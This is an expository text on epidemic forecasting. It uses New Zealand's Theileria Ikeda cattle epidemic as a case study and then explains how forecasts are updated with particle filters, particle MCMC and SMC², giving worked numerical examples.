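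The link between virus levels in wastewater and hospital admissions may differ so much between laboratories and sites that a single estimate suits few of them. In New York, *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* found a statewide correlation of 0.42 between virus levels and admissions ten days later, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.73 depending on the laboratory. One remedy is to represent each site separately within the model. Somerset and colleagues give each treatment plant its own slowly changing deviation from a shared trend, and CDC's *Model overview* describes a joint model in which each plant covers only part of the population that produces the cases or admissions. A small site has few measurements, so its estimate depends heavily on the shared trend, and a local outbreak there may go unnoticed for some time.

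## How did this work for a tick-borne cattle disease in New Zealand?

In August 2012 two New Zealand dairy farms, one in Northland and one in Waikato, had outbreaks of anaemia during calving. The cause was Ikeda, a new strain of the tick-borne parasite *Theileria orientalis*. Milder strains had infected the country's cattle since at least the 1980s. Most affected farms lost few animals. *Review of the New Zealand Theileria orientalis Ikeda Type Epidemic* (Lawrence, Gedye and colleagues, 2021) gives a median death rate of 0.23%. But one outbreak among cattle newly moved into an infected area cost more than NZ\$1 million.

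By November 2013 the disease had clearly taken hold, and Jewell and Brown began forecasting its spread, updating the forecasts monthly as new cases came in. They had good records of the cattle. The government's farm register gave the location and the number of dairy and beef animals for 100,288 herds, of which 633 had a confirmed infection by 1 August 2014. The national tracing database held 611,230 movement records from January 2012 to July 2013. These linked 520,940 ordered pairs of herds out of about ten billion possible pairs, so the average herd sent cattle to about five others.

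Nobody had measured the tick population nationally. Jewell (2016), in *Forecasting for outbreaks of vector-borne diseases*, explains that this made prediction difficult because forecasters did not know whether the disease could spread in a new district if a truck delivered an infected cow there. There was also slight uncertainty about the carrier, because some researchers suspected that a biting fly living in the same regions as the tick also spread the disease.

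### The risk to one herd

In Jewell and Brown's model a herd is susceptible, infected or detected. There is no removed state, because cattle carry the parasite for life and an infected herd therefore stays infectious. The rate at which infected herd $i$ infects susceptible herd $j$ is

$$
\beta_{ij}(t)=s(t)\,\zeta^{\kappa_j}\,p_{k(j)}\left[\beta_1\frac{\delta}{(\delta^2+d_{ij}^2)^{1.2}}+\beta_2\,c_{ij}\right]
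$$

The bracket describes two routes of infection. The first is local spread, for example by wild animals that carry ticks from farm to farm, and depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the herds. The second is recorded cattle movements, where $c_{ij}$ is the average number of cattle moved from $i$ to $j$ per day and $\beta_2$ is the chance that a movement passes on the infection, before scaling by the terms outside the bracket.

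Those outside terms describe the herd at risk. The season is $s(t)$, and $\zeta$ is the susceptibility of dairy herds relative to other herds ($\kappa_j$ is 1 for dairy herds and 0 for the rest). The tick term $p_{k(j)}$ is between 0 and 1 for the region $k$ where herd $j$ is kept. It multiplies the terms for both routes, so an infected cow that arrives in a district without ticks adds almost nothing to the pressure.

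Together these terms can make a large difference. If transmission is four times as high in winter as in summer, dairy herds are five times as susceptible as others, and $p$ is 0.98 in a region full of ticks and 0.02 in one with hardly any, then a dairy herd in the first region in winter is under roughly 1,000 times as much infection pressure as a beef herd in the second region in summer, at the same distance from the same infected herd.

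The distance term falls off slowly. Far from the source, doubling the distance cuts the rate by a factor of about 5.3, but the ring between 20 and 40 km has four times the area of the ring between 10 and 20 km. If herds are spread evenly, an infected herd therefore infects about three-quarters as many herds in the outer ring as in the inner one. Jewell and Brown fixed the exponent at 1.2 to make $\beta_1$ and $\delta$ easier to estimate separately.

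The time from infection to detection follows a gamma distribution with a fixed shape and an unknown average. The estimated average was 73 days. At that value, vets would find 95% of infected herds between about 20 and 160 days after infection.

### Estimating the tick term

Jewell and Brown had two sources for $p_k$. The first was Allen Heath, a tick specialist who classed each of the 72 regions as high, medium or low risk. They turned each class into a Beta distribution, a standard prior for a number between 0 and 1. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior carries about as much information as testing $a+b$ herds and finding $a$ of them positive.

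| Heath's class | Prior for $p_k$ | Average | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Beta(51, 1) | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.0 |
| Medium | Beta(20, 20) | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Low | Beta(1, 50) | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.07 |

The second source was stored blood that vets had collected to monitor bovine viral diarrhoea, an unrelated disease. After the outbreak began, laboratories tested it for *Theileria orientalis* of any strain. Because the parasite needs a carrier, a positive herd suggests that ticks are active nearby, whatever their number. If $x_k$ of the $n_k$ herds tested in region $k$ were positive, the model takes

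$$
x_k\sim\mathrm{Bin}(n_k,\,p_k)
$$

Combining the two sources only requires adding the numbers of positive and negative herds to the prior's two parameters. If 6 of 20 herds test positive in a medium region, the Beta(20, 20) prior becomes Beta(26, 34), and its mean falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

The epidemic then revises this estimate through the joint likelihood described in the previous section. With the other parameters held fixed, the posterior for one region is

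$$
p(p_k\mid\cdot)\;\propto\;p_k^{\,a+x_k+m_k-1}\,(1-p_k)^{\,b+n_k-x_k-1}\,e^{-p_kE_k}
$$

where $m_k$ is the number of infected herds in the region and $E_k$ is the number of infections the model would have expected there if $p_k$ were 1. Take the region with an average of 0.43 and let $E_k$ be 10. If no herd there has caught the disease, the average drops to 0.39. If ten herds have caught it, the average rises to 0.48. Where the infection has not yet arrived, $E_k$ is close to zero and the cases change nothing. This is how the model separates a region with few ticks from one that has simply not received an infected animal. The shifts are modest, and Jewell and Brown likewise found that the blood samples had the most influence on $p_k$, while the cases moderated the estimates for individual regions.

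### Why the tick term is only a proxy

Jewell and Brown mention that a herd's blood test results depend not only on ticks but also on how much contact the cattle have with the carrier, their genetics and the sensitivity of the test. They therefore interpret $p_k$ as the risk that an infection spreads through a herd once it arrives.

Counting any strain creates a further problem, because Ikeda is one of the strains. *Prevalence and spatial distribution of cattle herds infected with Theileria orientalis* (Gias, Heuer and colleagues, 2016) describes tests on blood collected from 722 herds between November 2012 and June 2013, which probably overlap heavily with the data in the model. In Northland, 33 of 35 herds had Ikeda. *Theileria Veterinary Handbook 2* (McFadden and Marchant, 2015) adds the counts for any strain, which were 34 of the 35 herds in Northland and 105 of 191 in Auckland and Waikato,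 where 63 had Ikeda. So most of the positive herds in these regions were part of the epidemic. The same infections could raise $p_k$ once through the blood samples and again through the case list, although the model treats the two as independent given $p_k$. Leaving out the herds with Ikeda would not solve this, since Northland would then have only one positive herd despite its many ticks.

The proxy can also miss ticks where the parasite has barely reached. In Manawatū and Whanganui, in the south of the North Island, only 5 of 100 herds tested positive for any strain in 2013. A year later, 17 of 90 did, though the second test was more sensitive. If a region classed as low had the 2013 result, its $p_k$ would have averaged 0.04, and every herd in it would have seemed nearly safe.

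### A season with steps

Detections rose in spring and autumn and fell in summer and winter. Jewell and Brown first modelled the seasonal effect on transmission as a smooth curve made of four cubic pieces, one for each quarter of the year. They then tried a square wave, which holds transmission constant within each quarter and jumps between quarters. They fixed the height of the summer quarter at 1 and estimated the other three, because otherwise doubling all four heights and halving $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ would give the same model.

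They fitted each version to the data up to 1 August 2014, then simulated the epidemic again from 1 February. The smooth curve greatly over-predicted the number of cases, and the square wave came much closer. This surprised them, but it agrees with laboratory work on related ticks, which die much faster below about 93% relative humidity. Both versions had already been fitted to the outcome, though, so the comparison tests their fit and gives little evidence about how well they forecast.

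The prior means set the seasonal heights at 1 for summer, 4 for winter, and 0.02 each for autumn and spring. With these heights, the square wave almost stops transmission for two whole quarters. The smooth curve touches 0.02 only for an instant twice a year and averages 0.51, 2.01, 2.01 and 0.51 over the four quarters, so it can't represent three months without transmission. Because the priors favoured a near-total stop in autumn and spring, the later finding that transmission was negligible in those quarters rests partly on an assumption.

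With a square wave, the MCMC chain could not reliably estimate the phase, the date on which the quarters begin. If the chain has placed ten infections in the last week of winter and then proposes to end winter a week earlier, each of those infections moves into a quarter with 1/200 of the transmission. The likelihood falls sharply, and the algorithm rejects the proposal. Jewell and Brown instead fixed the phase using Heath's 1985 account of the tick, so that the winter quarter runs from mid-June to mid-September.

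A smooth curve would not have removed the difficulty entirely, because its phase is confounded with the delay from infection to detection. The middle of the winter quarter is around 28 July, and 73 days later is 9 October, in the middle of the spring rise in cases. If the quarter started on 1 July and the delay were 55 days, cases would peak on the same date. The width of the peak might help to separate phase from delay, but only if the assumed shape of the delay distribution is right.

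The later date is at least as plausible biologically. Lawrence and colleagues report that nymphs, the young stage of tick that survives the winter, feed mainly from July to September. Infection levels in cattle peak four to six weeks after infected ticks feed. If infections occur at a steady rate, a delay of 55 days instead of 73 means about a quarter fewer undetected infections at any time.

### Four analyses

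Jewell and Brown report four of their monthly analyses. They fitted the model with a version of the reversible-jump MCMC method described earlier, which also estimated the infection dates and the undetected infections. In *Outbreak response forecasting for vector borne diseases*, Jewell (2016) says that graphics processors shortened the fitting to an overnight run. Four chains started from random values agreed closely, though they moved less freely than Jewell and Brown wanted.

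| Analysis date | Susceptibility of dairy herds relative to others | Average time from infection to detection | Forecast compared with cases by 1 August 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 2013 | about 8 | 73 days | far too high |
| 1 February 2014 | about 8 | 73 days | far too high |
| 1 May 2014 | about 5 | 73 days | closer, but still too high |
| 1 August 2014 | about 5 | 73 days | no later cases to compare |

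The estimated rate of local transmission fell markedly after February 2014, and the estimated chance that a cattle movement passes on the infection fell during the year. The estimated share of the remaining transmission that occurred in winter rose. Jewell and Brown link these changes to the flattening of the case curve.

The steady 73 days is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers held the phase fixed in every analysis, and they acknowledge that it essentially dictates the delay. An error of two or three weeks in the start of winter would have shifted all four estimates together.

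The dairy figures may also partly reflect dairy farmers being more likely to notice sick cattle. *Epidemiology of the epidemic of bovine anaemia associated with Theileria orientalis (Ikeda)* (Pomroy, Gias and colleagues, 2016) reports that 392 of the 496 case herds up to March 2014, or 79%, were dairy herds. Dairy farmers see their cows at every milking, while beef cattle on large hill farms may go unobserved for long periods. The model assumes that vets eventually find every infected herd, after the same average delay for beef as for dairy, so it treats a shortage of beef cases as resistance to infection. Better reporting by beef farmers could lower the ratio from 8 to 5 without any change in susceptibility.

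### The forecast record

Each forecast covered the next six months. The November and February forecasts predicted that exponential growth would continue well into 2014, but growth slowed. The news site Scoop reported 473 confirmed farms up to February 2014, so the total rose by only about a third in the six months to August.

The May forecast used 126 more cases and was much better. Even so, Jewell and Brown describe the number of detections by 1 August as "lying on the 0.01 percentile of the predictive distribution". Taken literally, this means the forecast put the chance of a count that low at one in 10,000. If they meant the 0.01 quantile, the chance was one in 100. Either way, the count fell below the forecast's 95% interval.

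It was also an easier test, because the comparison covers three months instead of six, and May to August falls mostly in the quiet period between the autumn and spring peaks. The August forecast covered the spring peak, but the study ended before those cases were reported.

The forecasts did better on timing. They predicted faster detection in autumn and spring, as in earlier years, because infections from the summer and winter quarters are detected about ten weeks later.

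### Why the forecasts were too high

Jewell and Brown first attribute the over-prediction to differences between herds that the model leaves out, a common problem in epidemic models. The most exposed herds catch a disease first, so the remaining ones are harder to infect and growth slows even if nobody changes anything. The model includes each herd's region, location, type and recorded movements, but not its pasture, tick treatments or past exposure to milder strains. Case data can only partly test this explanation, because each herd enters the case list once. Hidden differences between herds therefore show up mainly as a slowdown, which looks much like a real fall in transmission.

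They also suggest that the cattle industry adapted to the disease and that farmers reported fewer of their outbreaks. Other data can help here, because laboratories recorded cases of anaemia in cattle whether or not anyone tested for Ikeda. According to McFadden and Marchant, the gap between these reports and confirmed cases was large in spring 2013 and then appeared to narrow. Laboratories were therefore probably confirming a larger share of the cases they saw, which would make the curve of confirmed cases steeper. Outbreaks on farms that had stopped calling the vet would be missing from both series.

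Blood surveys do not depend on anybody calling the vet, and they point to infections on a much larger scale than the case list.

| Region | Herds with Ikeda, January–June 2013 | Herds with Ikeda, January–June 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northland | 94% | not reported |
| Auckland and Waikato | 33% | 54% |
| Bay of Plenty | 10% | 31% |
| Gisborne and Hawke's Bay | 12% | 34% |
| Taranaki | 6% | 9% |
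| Manawatū and Whanganui | 1% | 12% |

Even if Auckland and Waikato had only a tenth of the country's 100,288 herds, an infected share of 33% would mean about 3,300 infected herds there by mid-2013. Vets had confirmed 496 in the whole country by the following March. The samples may not be typical, because they came from farms in a voluntary disease programme and from cattle awaiting export, but that would hardly explain so large a difference. In Gisborne and Hawke's Bay, the infected share nearly tripled in a year while reported outbreaks rose only slightly. McFadden, Vink and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring an epidemic of Theileria-associated bovine anaemia (Ikeda) in cattle herds*, conclude that outbreaks there went unobserved or unconfirmed, possibly because many of the farms keep beef cattle with little supervision.

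These surveys suggest another reason for the early over-prediction, which Jewell and Brown don't discuss. The infection was already widespread in early 2013, so much of the steep rise in confirmed cases that year may have come from vets detecting existing infections. In late 2013, around the time of the first forecast, the Ministry for Primary Industries moved the Ikeda test to regional laboratories and began to subsidise it. More testing raises the case count, but in a model with a constant detection delay, the rise can only come from transmission. Fitting a version in which detection could speed up would test this idea directly.

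The fixed delay also affects the map of undetected infections. Jewell and Brown found high probabilities of hidden infection only in northern Waikato and Auckland, yet almost every Northland herd in the blood survey had Ikeda. With an average delay of 73 days, an infected herd in the model has about a three-in-a-million chance of going undetected for a year. The model therefore counts a herd that caught the disease in 2012 and never reported it as uninfected. Such herds were probably common. Lawrence and colleagues report that, on average, 87% of the cows in a herd were already infected by the time anyone saw the first clinical case. The stored blood also shows that one of seven farms under routine monitoring had Ikeda in December 2011, eight months before anyone diagnosed the disease.

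Another weakness is that each fit uses one set of transmission rates for the whole epidemic. If the first 500 infections happened at one rate and the next 126 at half that rate, the fitted value would be about 83% of the original rate, and the forecast would start with a rate about two-thirds higher than the current one. This may be why the May forecast was still too high after the parameters had moved in the right direction. Infected herds never stop being infectious in the model, and almost all herds were still officially susceptible, so little apart from the season could slow the simulated epidemic.

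### Movements missing from the records

In the fitted model, recorded cattle movements carried little risk while local spread reached surprisingly far, and these two results are hard to accept together. In earlier studies of foot-and-mouth disease, avian influenza and equine influenza, most transmission between herds happened within 5 km.

One explanation is that wild animals carried infected ticks between farms. A tick feeds on a new host at each of its three life stages, so it could pick up the parasite from a cow as a larva, travel on a deer or hare as a nymph and infect another herd as an adult. Jewell and Brown think missing records are a more plausible cause. The tracing system was new, and they believed many farmers did not comply with it. When an infected cow makes an unrecorded trip of 100 km, $c_{ij}$ is zero, so the model can attribute the new infection only to the distance term.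 This raises the estimate of long-range local spread and lowers the estimate of $\beta_2$.

Errors in matching the databases have the same effect. Some people who registered movements had several farms, and the analysis divided each of their movements equally among all possible pairs of farms. Because the network has so few real links, assigning a movement to the wrong farm leaves the true link at zero.

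Other evidence supports the importance of cattle movements. Pomroy and colleagues used the same tracing system and found that the odds of having received cattle were twice as high for case farms as for other farms (odds ratio 2.03, 95% interval 1.52 to 2.71). The cattle that case farms received had also travelled 26 km further on average. They conclude that infected cattle carried the parasite into new regions, and that ticks then probably became more important for local spread. Infected herds clustered within 15 km and 20 to 30 days of each other.

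These findings can be consistent with a low $\beta_2$. The odds ratio depends only on whether a farm received cattle, while the model counts a movement as a risk only if the source herd is classed as infected. The model classed most of the unreported herds as healthy, so it would have treated movements from them as harmless.

The records also lose the timing of movements. On 1 June, known as moving day, thousands of New Zealand's contract dairy farmers change farms, often taking their herds several hundred kilometres. Lawrence and colleagues say these moves rapidly accelerated the epidemic in 2013 and again in 2014. The model converts each movement into a constant daily average, so a single move of 300 cows becomes about half a cow a day, all year. Its movement data end in July 2013, so the forecasts had no information about which farms would exchange cattle in June 2014.

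The tracing records cannot be used to identify the movements missing from them, but an audit of farms or a genetic comparison of parasites from different herds could help find them. Jewell and Brown cite a genetic typing study as strong evidence that moved cattle spread the infection.

### Where the disease went

Jewell and Brown's forecast maps showed the probability that each herd would be infected six months later. The herds with high probabilities were in the north of the North Island. Each herd further south had a low probability, but there were so many of them that the model still predicted a significant number of cases there. This matched the pattern of cases up to August 2014, although Jewell and Brown warned that predictions for individual herds were likely to be inaccurate.

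In spring 2014 the disease spread south into districts that officials had considered poorly suited to ticks, and in October vets confirmed it in a dairy herd on the West Coast of the South Island. The Ministry for Primary Industries asked vets across the country to send in ticks. Only eight replied, but their samples and other reports showed ticks in four places outside the known range. The model's priors had come from expert opinion, which for a region in the low class counted as much as about 50 herd tests.

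Kagena's 2025 master's thesis at Massey University, *Impacts of Climate Change on Tick-Borne Diseases in Livestock*, reports 11,417 confirmed cases between September 2012 and August 2024. Its regional figures, when grouped, show that the distribution of cases changed.

| Area | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northland, Auckland, Waikato, Bay of Plenty | 5,228 (85%) | 1,597 (54%) | 1,245 (55%) |
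| Taranaki, Manawatū-Whanganui | 637 (10%) | 1,018 (34%) | 739 (33%) |
| Rest of the North Island | 197 (3%) | 229 (8%) | 154 (7%) |
| South Island | 95 (2%) | 139 (5%) | 106 (5%) |

The maps therefore correctly predicted where most cases would occur in the first few years, but they poorly predicted the longer run, when a third of cases came from Taranaki and Manawatū-Whanganui. Some of the shift is due to falling case numbers in the north. Where ticks are plentiful, cattle now catch the parasite as calves and rarely become ill as adults, so fewer farms there send samples to a laboratory.

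The mid-2014 slowdown was also temporary. Kagena's count for 2013–2016 is nearly ten times the 633 herds on the list in August 2014, although some farms may appear more than once. The early forecasts were badly wrong about the next six months, but the epidemic later grew far more than the flattening curve suggested.

Lawrence and colleagues describe two later models of which places were at risk. The first, based on the climate that ticks need, classed 75% of North Island cattle farms and 3% of South Island ones as suitable habitat. The second estimated where the disease itself could spread, and classed 99% of North Island farms and 64% of South Island ones as potentially suitable. The South Island has had only 3% of confirmed cases, although the national percentages imply that it has about 29% of all cattle farms. Its share of cases is much closer to what would be expected from the habitat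 model. By 2024, the disease had become endemic in the same areas as the tick, which are a large part of the North Island and some northern districts of the South Island (Lawrence, Gedye and colleagues, 2024, *Theileria orientalis Ikeda infection detected in red deer*).

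## How is the forecast updated when new data arrive?

The simplest way to update a forecast is to add the new cases to the data and refit the whole model by MCMC, as Jewell and Brown did overnight once a month. That schedule is manageable for a disease that vets detect about ten weeks after infection. Foot-and-mouth disease spreads much faster, and Welding and Neal (2019), in *Real time analysis of epidemic data*, base their time limit on the working day. Reports arrive between about nine and six, and the authorities need results by the next morning, which leaves roughly 12 hours for computation.

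### Why refitting gets slower

Each MCMC iteration computes the likelihood of the whole epidemic so far, so it takes at least twice as long on day 200 as on day 100. The chain also needs more iterations, because a longer case list has more hidden infection dates, which slow its mixing. Welding and Neal used 60,000 iterations to fit the first few days of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria, but 1.5 million for each of their comparison fits between days 11 and 32. Even if the number of iterations stayed the same, a forecaster who refitted daily for 200 days would process 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 days of data, about a hundred times the 200 days that surveillance had collected.

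In *Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (2016), Birrell, Wernisch and colleagues fitted a pandemic influenza model to 245 days of data in seven age groups. This took 700,000 iterations and almost four hours on a desktop computer with eight processors. A run of that length can finish overnight, but it leaves little time to run a second version of the model with different assumptions, which a forecaster facing a new disease will usually want to do.

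### Yesterday's posterior becomes today's prior

Bayes' rule does not require all the data at once. If $y_{1:t}$ stands for the data from day 1 to day $t$, then

$$
p(\theta\mid y_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid y_{1:t-1})\;p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},\theta)
$$

Yesterday's posterior, $p(\theta\mid y_{1:t-1})$, serves as today's prior. The update multiplies it by the probability of today's data given $\theta$ and the earlier data. In the New Zealand blood-test example, 6 positives among 20 results changed a Beta(20, 20) prior to a Beta(26, 34) posterior. If the laboratory had sent the results in two batches of 10, with 2 positives in the first and 4 in the second, the first update would have given Beta(22, 28) and the second the same Beta(26, 34).

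In an epidemic the hidden state also has to move forward each day. For given parameters, this takes two lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(x_t\mid y_{1:t-1},\theta)&=\sum_{x_{t-1}}p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta)\,p(x_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1},\theta)\\
p(x_t\mid y_{1:t},\theta)&\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)\,p(x_t\mid y_{1:t-1},\theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line uses the transition rule to predict today's state, and the bottom line corrects the prediction with today's data. The calculation doesn't reuse the older data, because yesterday's distribution already contains their information about today's state.

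The posterior for an epidemic has no simple formula, unlike a Beta distribution, which two numbers fully describe. Forecasters therefore store it as a large collection of simulated epidemics, or particles, each with a weight. Methods for updating this collection are called sequential Monte Carlo methods, or particle filters.

Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, used a COVID-19 simulator for Chicago that can save its complete state to a file, including how many people are at each stage of the disease and when each person will move to the next stage. The next run starts from that file with a new transmission rate, so the computer does not have to simulate the epidemic again from its first week. Each period's posterior for the transmission rate and the reporting fraction becomes the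 prior for the next period.

### One step of a particle filter

Steyn and colleagues teach the particle filter with the renewal equation from the first section, applied to infections instead of reported cases. Expected new infections are then $R_t$ times a weighted sum of earlier infections. Since nobody observes infections, the equation serves as the filter's transition rule, and the reported cases are noisy observations of infections.

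To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each step is a week and that people infect others exactly one week after catching the disease, so the sum is just last week's infections. It uses three particles, where a real filter uses thousands, and each particle had 10 infections last week.

The filter first propagates the particles, simulating each one a week forward. For each particle, it draws a new $R$ from a random walk and then a random number of infections. Suppose the values of $R$ are 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7, and the particles end up with 5, 10 and 20 infections.

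Next the filter weights each particle by the probability of the new data given its number of infections. Surveillance reports 40% of infections, and this week 6 reports arrive. For a particle with 5 infections, the expected number of reports is 2, so the Poisson probability of 6 reports is $e^{-2}\,2^6/6!\approx 0.012$.

| $R$ | Infections | Expected reports | Probability of 6 reports | Share of the total weight |
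| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 4 | 0.104 | 44% |
| 1.7 | 20 | 8 | 0.122 | 51% |

Weighting the particles after the reports arrive raises their average number of infections from 11.7 to 14.9. The estimate of $R$ also rises, from 1.13 to 1.38, although nobody can observe $R$, because the particles with a high $R$ tend to be the ones with enough infections to explain six reports.

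Finally, the filter resamples by drawing three particles with replacement, using the shares in the table as probabilities, and gives the drawn particles equal weights. There is an 86% chance that the particle with 5 infections disappears. A typical result is one copy of the particle with 10 infections and two copies of the one with 20. The following week, the filter makes separate random draws for each copy, so the two copies diverge. Resampling concentrates the computation on histories that fit the data. Without it, after a few weeks one particle would carry nearly all the weight and most of the computation would go to particles that barely affect the forecast, a problem statisticians call particle degeneracy.

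The usual measure of degeneracy is the effective sample size:

$$
\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}
$$

The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the example it is about 2.2, so the three weighted particles are equivalent to roughly 2.2 equally weighted ones. Many algorithms resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

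In the renewal equation, tomorrow's infections depend on infections from many earlier days, so the filter has to resample each particle's recent history along with its present state. If it resamples complete histories, after some months nearly all particles share the same few early histories. Steyn and colleagues resample only a fixed number of recent days, which must be longer than both the longest reporting delay and the longest gap between a case and the cases it causes. They find that 100,000 particles give stable estimates for their models.

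### The average weight

The plain average of the three unnormalised weights is 0.079. The three particles were equally likely before the reports arrived, so this average estimates the probability of seeing six reports given the earlier data, which is the factor $p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},\theta)$ in the recursion for the parameters.

Multiplying the averages from all the weeks gives an estimate of $p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)$, the sum over hidden histories from the first section that was far too long to compute. The estimate is random because each run of the filter draws different particles. But it is unbiased: its average over many runs equals the true likelihood, however few particles the filter uses. With few particles, a single run can be far from that average, and Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC^2*, note that the variance of the estimate grows as the record gets longer.

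### Why a plain filter loses track of fixed parameters

The example took the reporting fraction as known. Estimating it by giving each particle its own value, then giving more weight to the values that fit the data better, works badly for a reason largely unrelated to epidemics.

Two copies of a particle separate because their hidden states get fresh random draws at every step, but a fixed parameter has no transition rule, so the copies keep the same parameter values. Resampling can remove these values but never add any. If a filter starts with 1,000 particles that each have a different reporting fraction and resamples every day, about 630 of the values remain after one day and about 20 after 100 days, even if the data contain no information. Informative data remove them faster. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) describes the end of this process, when only one set of values survives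 and is very unlikely to be correct. The forecast then looks certain about the parameters only because the filter has discarded the alternatives.

Adding a little random noise to the parameters after each resampling keeps their values distinct. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) warns that this noise can accumulate until it greatly overstates the parameter uncertainty. If the data don't counter it, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 a day grows to a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 days, which is large for a parameter that the data have determined to within 0.05.

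Some parameters do change during an epidemic, so the model includes a random rule for how they change. In *Adaptive Bayesian Learning and Forecasting of Epidemic Evolution*, Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2020) borrowed methods for tracking ships and missiles, which may turn sharply at any moment. They let the infection and recovery rates for COVID-19 move at random between values on a fixed list, and used formulas instead of particles for the daily prediction and correction. After the lockdowns in Lombardy and the United States, the average error in forecasting the number of people currently infected was below 5% a week ahead and below 10% two weeks ahead. That number changes slowly, which probably made it easier to predict than new cases.

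The incubation period and the infectiousness of cattle relative to sheep don't change from day to day. In *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models*, Kantas, Doucet and colleagues (2014) review methods for estimating such constants and conclude that standard particle methods fail and that more elaborate algorithms are necessary.

### Particle MCMC

Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein (2010), in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, separated the two jobs. MCMC explores the parameters, and a particle filter handles the hidden states for each parameter value that the chain proposes. In its most common form, the algorithm proposes a new value $\theta^*$, runs a complete filter through the data to get an estimate $\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta^*)$, and accepts the proposal with probability

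$$
\min\left(1,\;\frac{\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)}{\hat p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}\times\frac{q(\theta\mid\theta^*)}{q(\theta^*\mid\theta)}\right)
$$

where $q$ describes how the algorithm proposes new values. This is the ordinary MCMC rule with an estimate in place of the likelihood. Surprisingly, the chain still converges to the exact posterior, whatever the number of particles.

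An example with only two parameter values, equally likely beforehand, shows why. The true likelihood is 0.08 for value A and 0.04 for value B. A crude filter returns either 0.04 or 0.12 for A, and either 0.02 or 0.06 for B, with equal probability, so its estimates are correct on average. The chain moves among the four combinations of value and estimate, and visits each in proportion to the estimate times the probability that the filter returns it. A's total is $0.5\times0.04+0.5\times0.12=0.08$ and B's is 0.04, so the chain spends twice as long at A, which matches their true posterior probabilities. This result requires that the filter be unbiased and that the algorithm keep the estimate it accepted instead of computing a new one at each comparison.

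A crude filter slows the chain, because after a large overestimate of the likelihood the chain rejects nearly every proposal until it gets another high estimate. Steyn and colleagues cite theory that the chain is most efficient when the logarithm of the likelihood estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.3, and they use 1,000 particles. For New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave, they needed 200 iterations, about ten seconds on a laptop, to estimate how much $R_t$ varied from day to day. That model has only one unknown parameter, and larger models take far longer. Particle MCMC also gets slower as data accumulate, as ordinary MCMC does, because every iteration runs a filter through the whole record.

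### SMC²: a filter inside each particle

Chopin and colleagues combined the recursion for the parameters with particle filters for the states. Their algorithm, SMC², keeps several hundred or more parameter particles, each with one set of parameter values and its own filter of state particles. When a day's data arrive, the algorithm does the following:

1. It moves every private filter forward by one day. This gives each parameter particle an average weight, the estimated probability of the new data under its parameter values.
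2. It multiplies each parameter particle's weight by that average.
3. If the effective sample size of the parameter particles falls below a threshold, commonly half their number, it resamples them together with their filters.
4. After resampling, it rejuvenates them. For each parameter particle it proposes new values, runs a new filter from the first day of data to the latest, and accepts or rejects the proposal by the particle MCMC rule.

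Suppose that two parameter particles in SMC² have reporting fractions of 40% and 20%, and that each has its own filter holding the 5, 10 and 20 infections from the three-particle example. The average weights are 0.079 and 0.039, so six reports double the odds in favour of 40%. This happens because the example gives both filters the same numbers of infections. In a long epidemic of unknown size, the filter with 20% reporting would hold about twice as many infections and the weights would be nearly equal, so SMC² doesn't solve the identifiability problem with case counts.

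Rejuvenation solves the loss of distinct parameter values by creating new values instead of only copying old ones. Temfack and Wyse propose the new values from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the current weighted particles, so the proposals land where the posterior already has most of its mass and don't need to be tuned by hand.

SMC² is exact in the sense that its parameter particles represent the model's true posterior at every date, even with a modest number of state particles. This holds because the weights use unbiased likelihood estimates and the rejuvenation moves leave the correct posterior unchanged. Using a finite number of parameter particles still introduces random error, which shrinks as that number grows. This exactness applies only to the posterior under the model, so if the model has the wrong delay distribution, SMC² converges on the wrong answer, as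 MCMC would.

With 500 parameter particles and 500 state particles each, the update on most days requires 250,000 one-day simulations. But one rejuvenation on day 100 requires 25 million, because every new filter has to run through all 100 days. Chopin and colleagues therefore call SMC² "a sequential but not an on-line algorithm". Rejuvenations usually become rarer as the epidemic goes on, because one more day of data changes a well-informed posterior only slightly. Even so, Chopin and colleagues suspect that no general method can keep both the error and the daily computation constant.

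Models with many regions or age groups need even more computation. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) cites an example in which the number of state particles has to grow exponentially with the number of hidden quantities to keep the likelihood estimate equally precise. Faster versions replay only a recent window of data, replace the private filters with ensemble Kalman filters, or resample each age group separately, but all of these are less exact.

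SMC² also estimates the probability of all the data so far under the model, averaged over the parameters, which forecasters can use to compare models during an epidemic. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) ran SMC² on an SEIR model and on a Hawkes process, in which each case temporarily raises the rate of new ones. It then averaged the two models' forecasts for Irish influenza and COVID-19 data, weighting each forecast by how well its model had explained the data so far.

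### From particles to a forecast

To forecast, the computer continues to propagate the particles but stops updating their weights, because there are no new data to update them with. If each of the three particles keeps its value of $R$ for another week, their expected infections are 3, 11 and 34, and their expected reports are 1.2, 4.4 and 13.6. With weights of 5%, 44% and 51%, the average forecast is 9.0 reports. Multiplying the average number of infections by the average $R$ and the reporting fraction would give 8.2, because it ignores that the particles with more infections also have a higher $R$.

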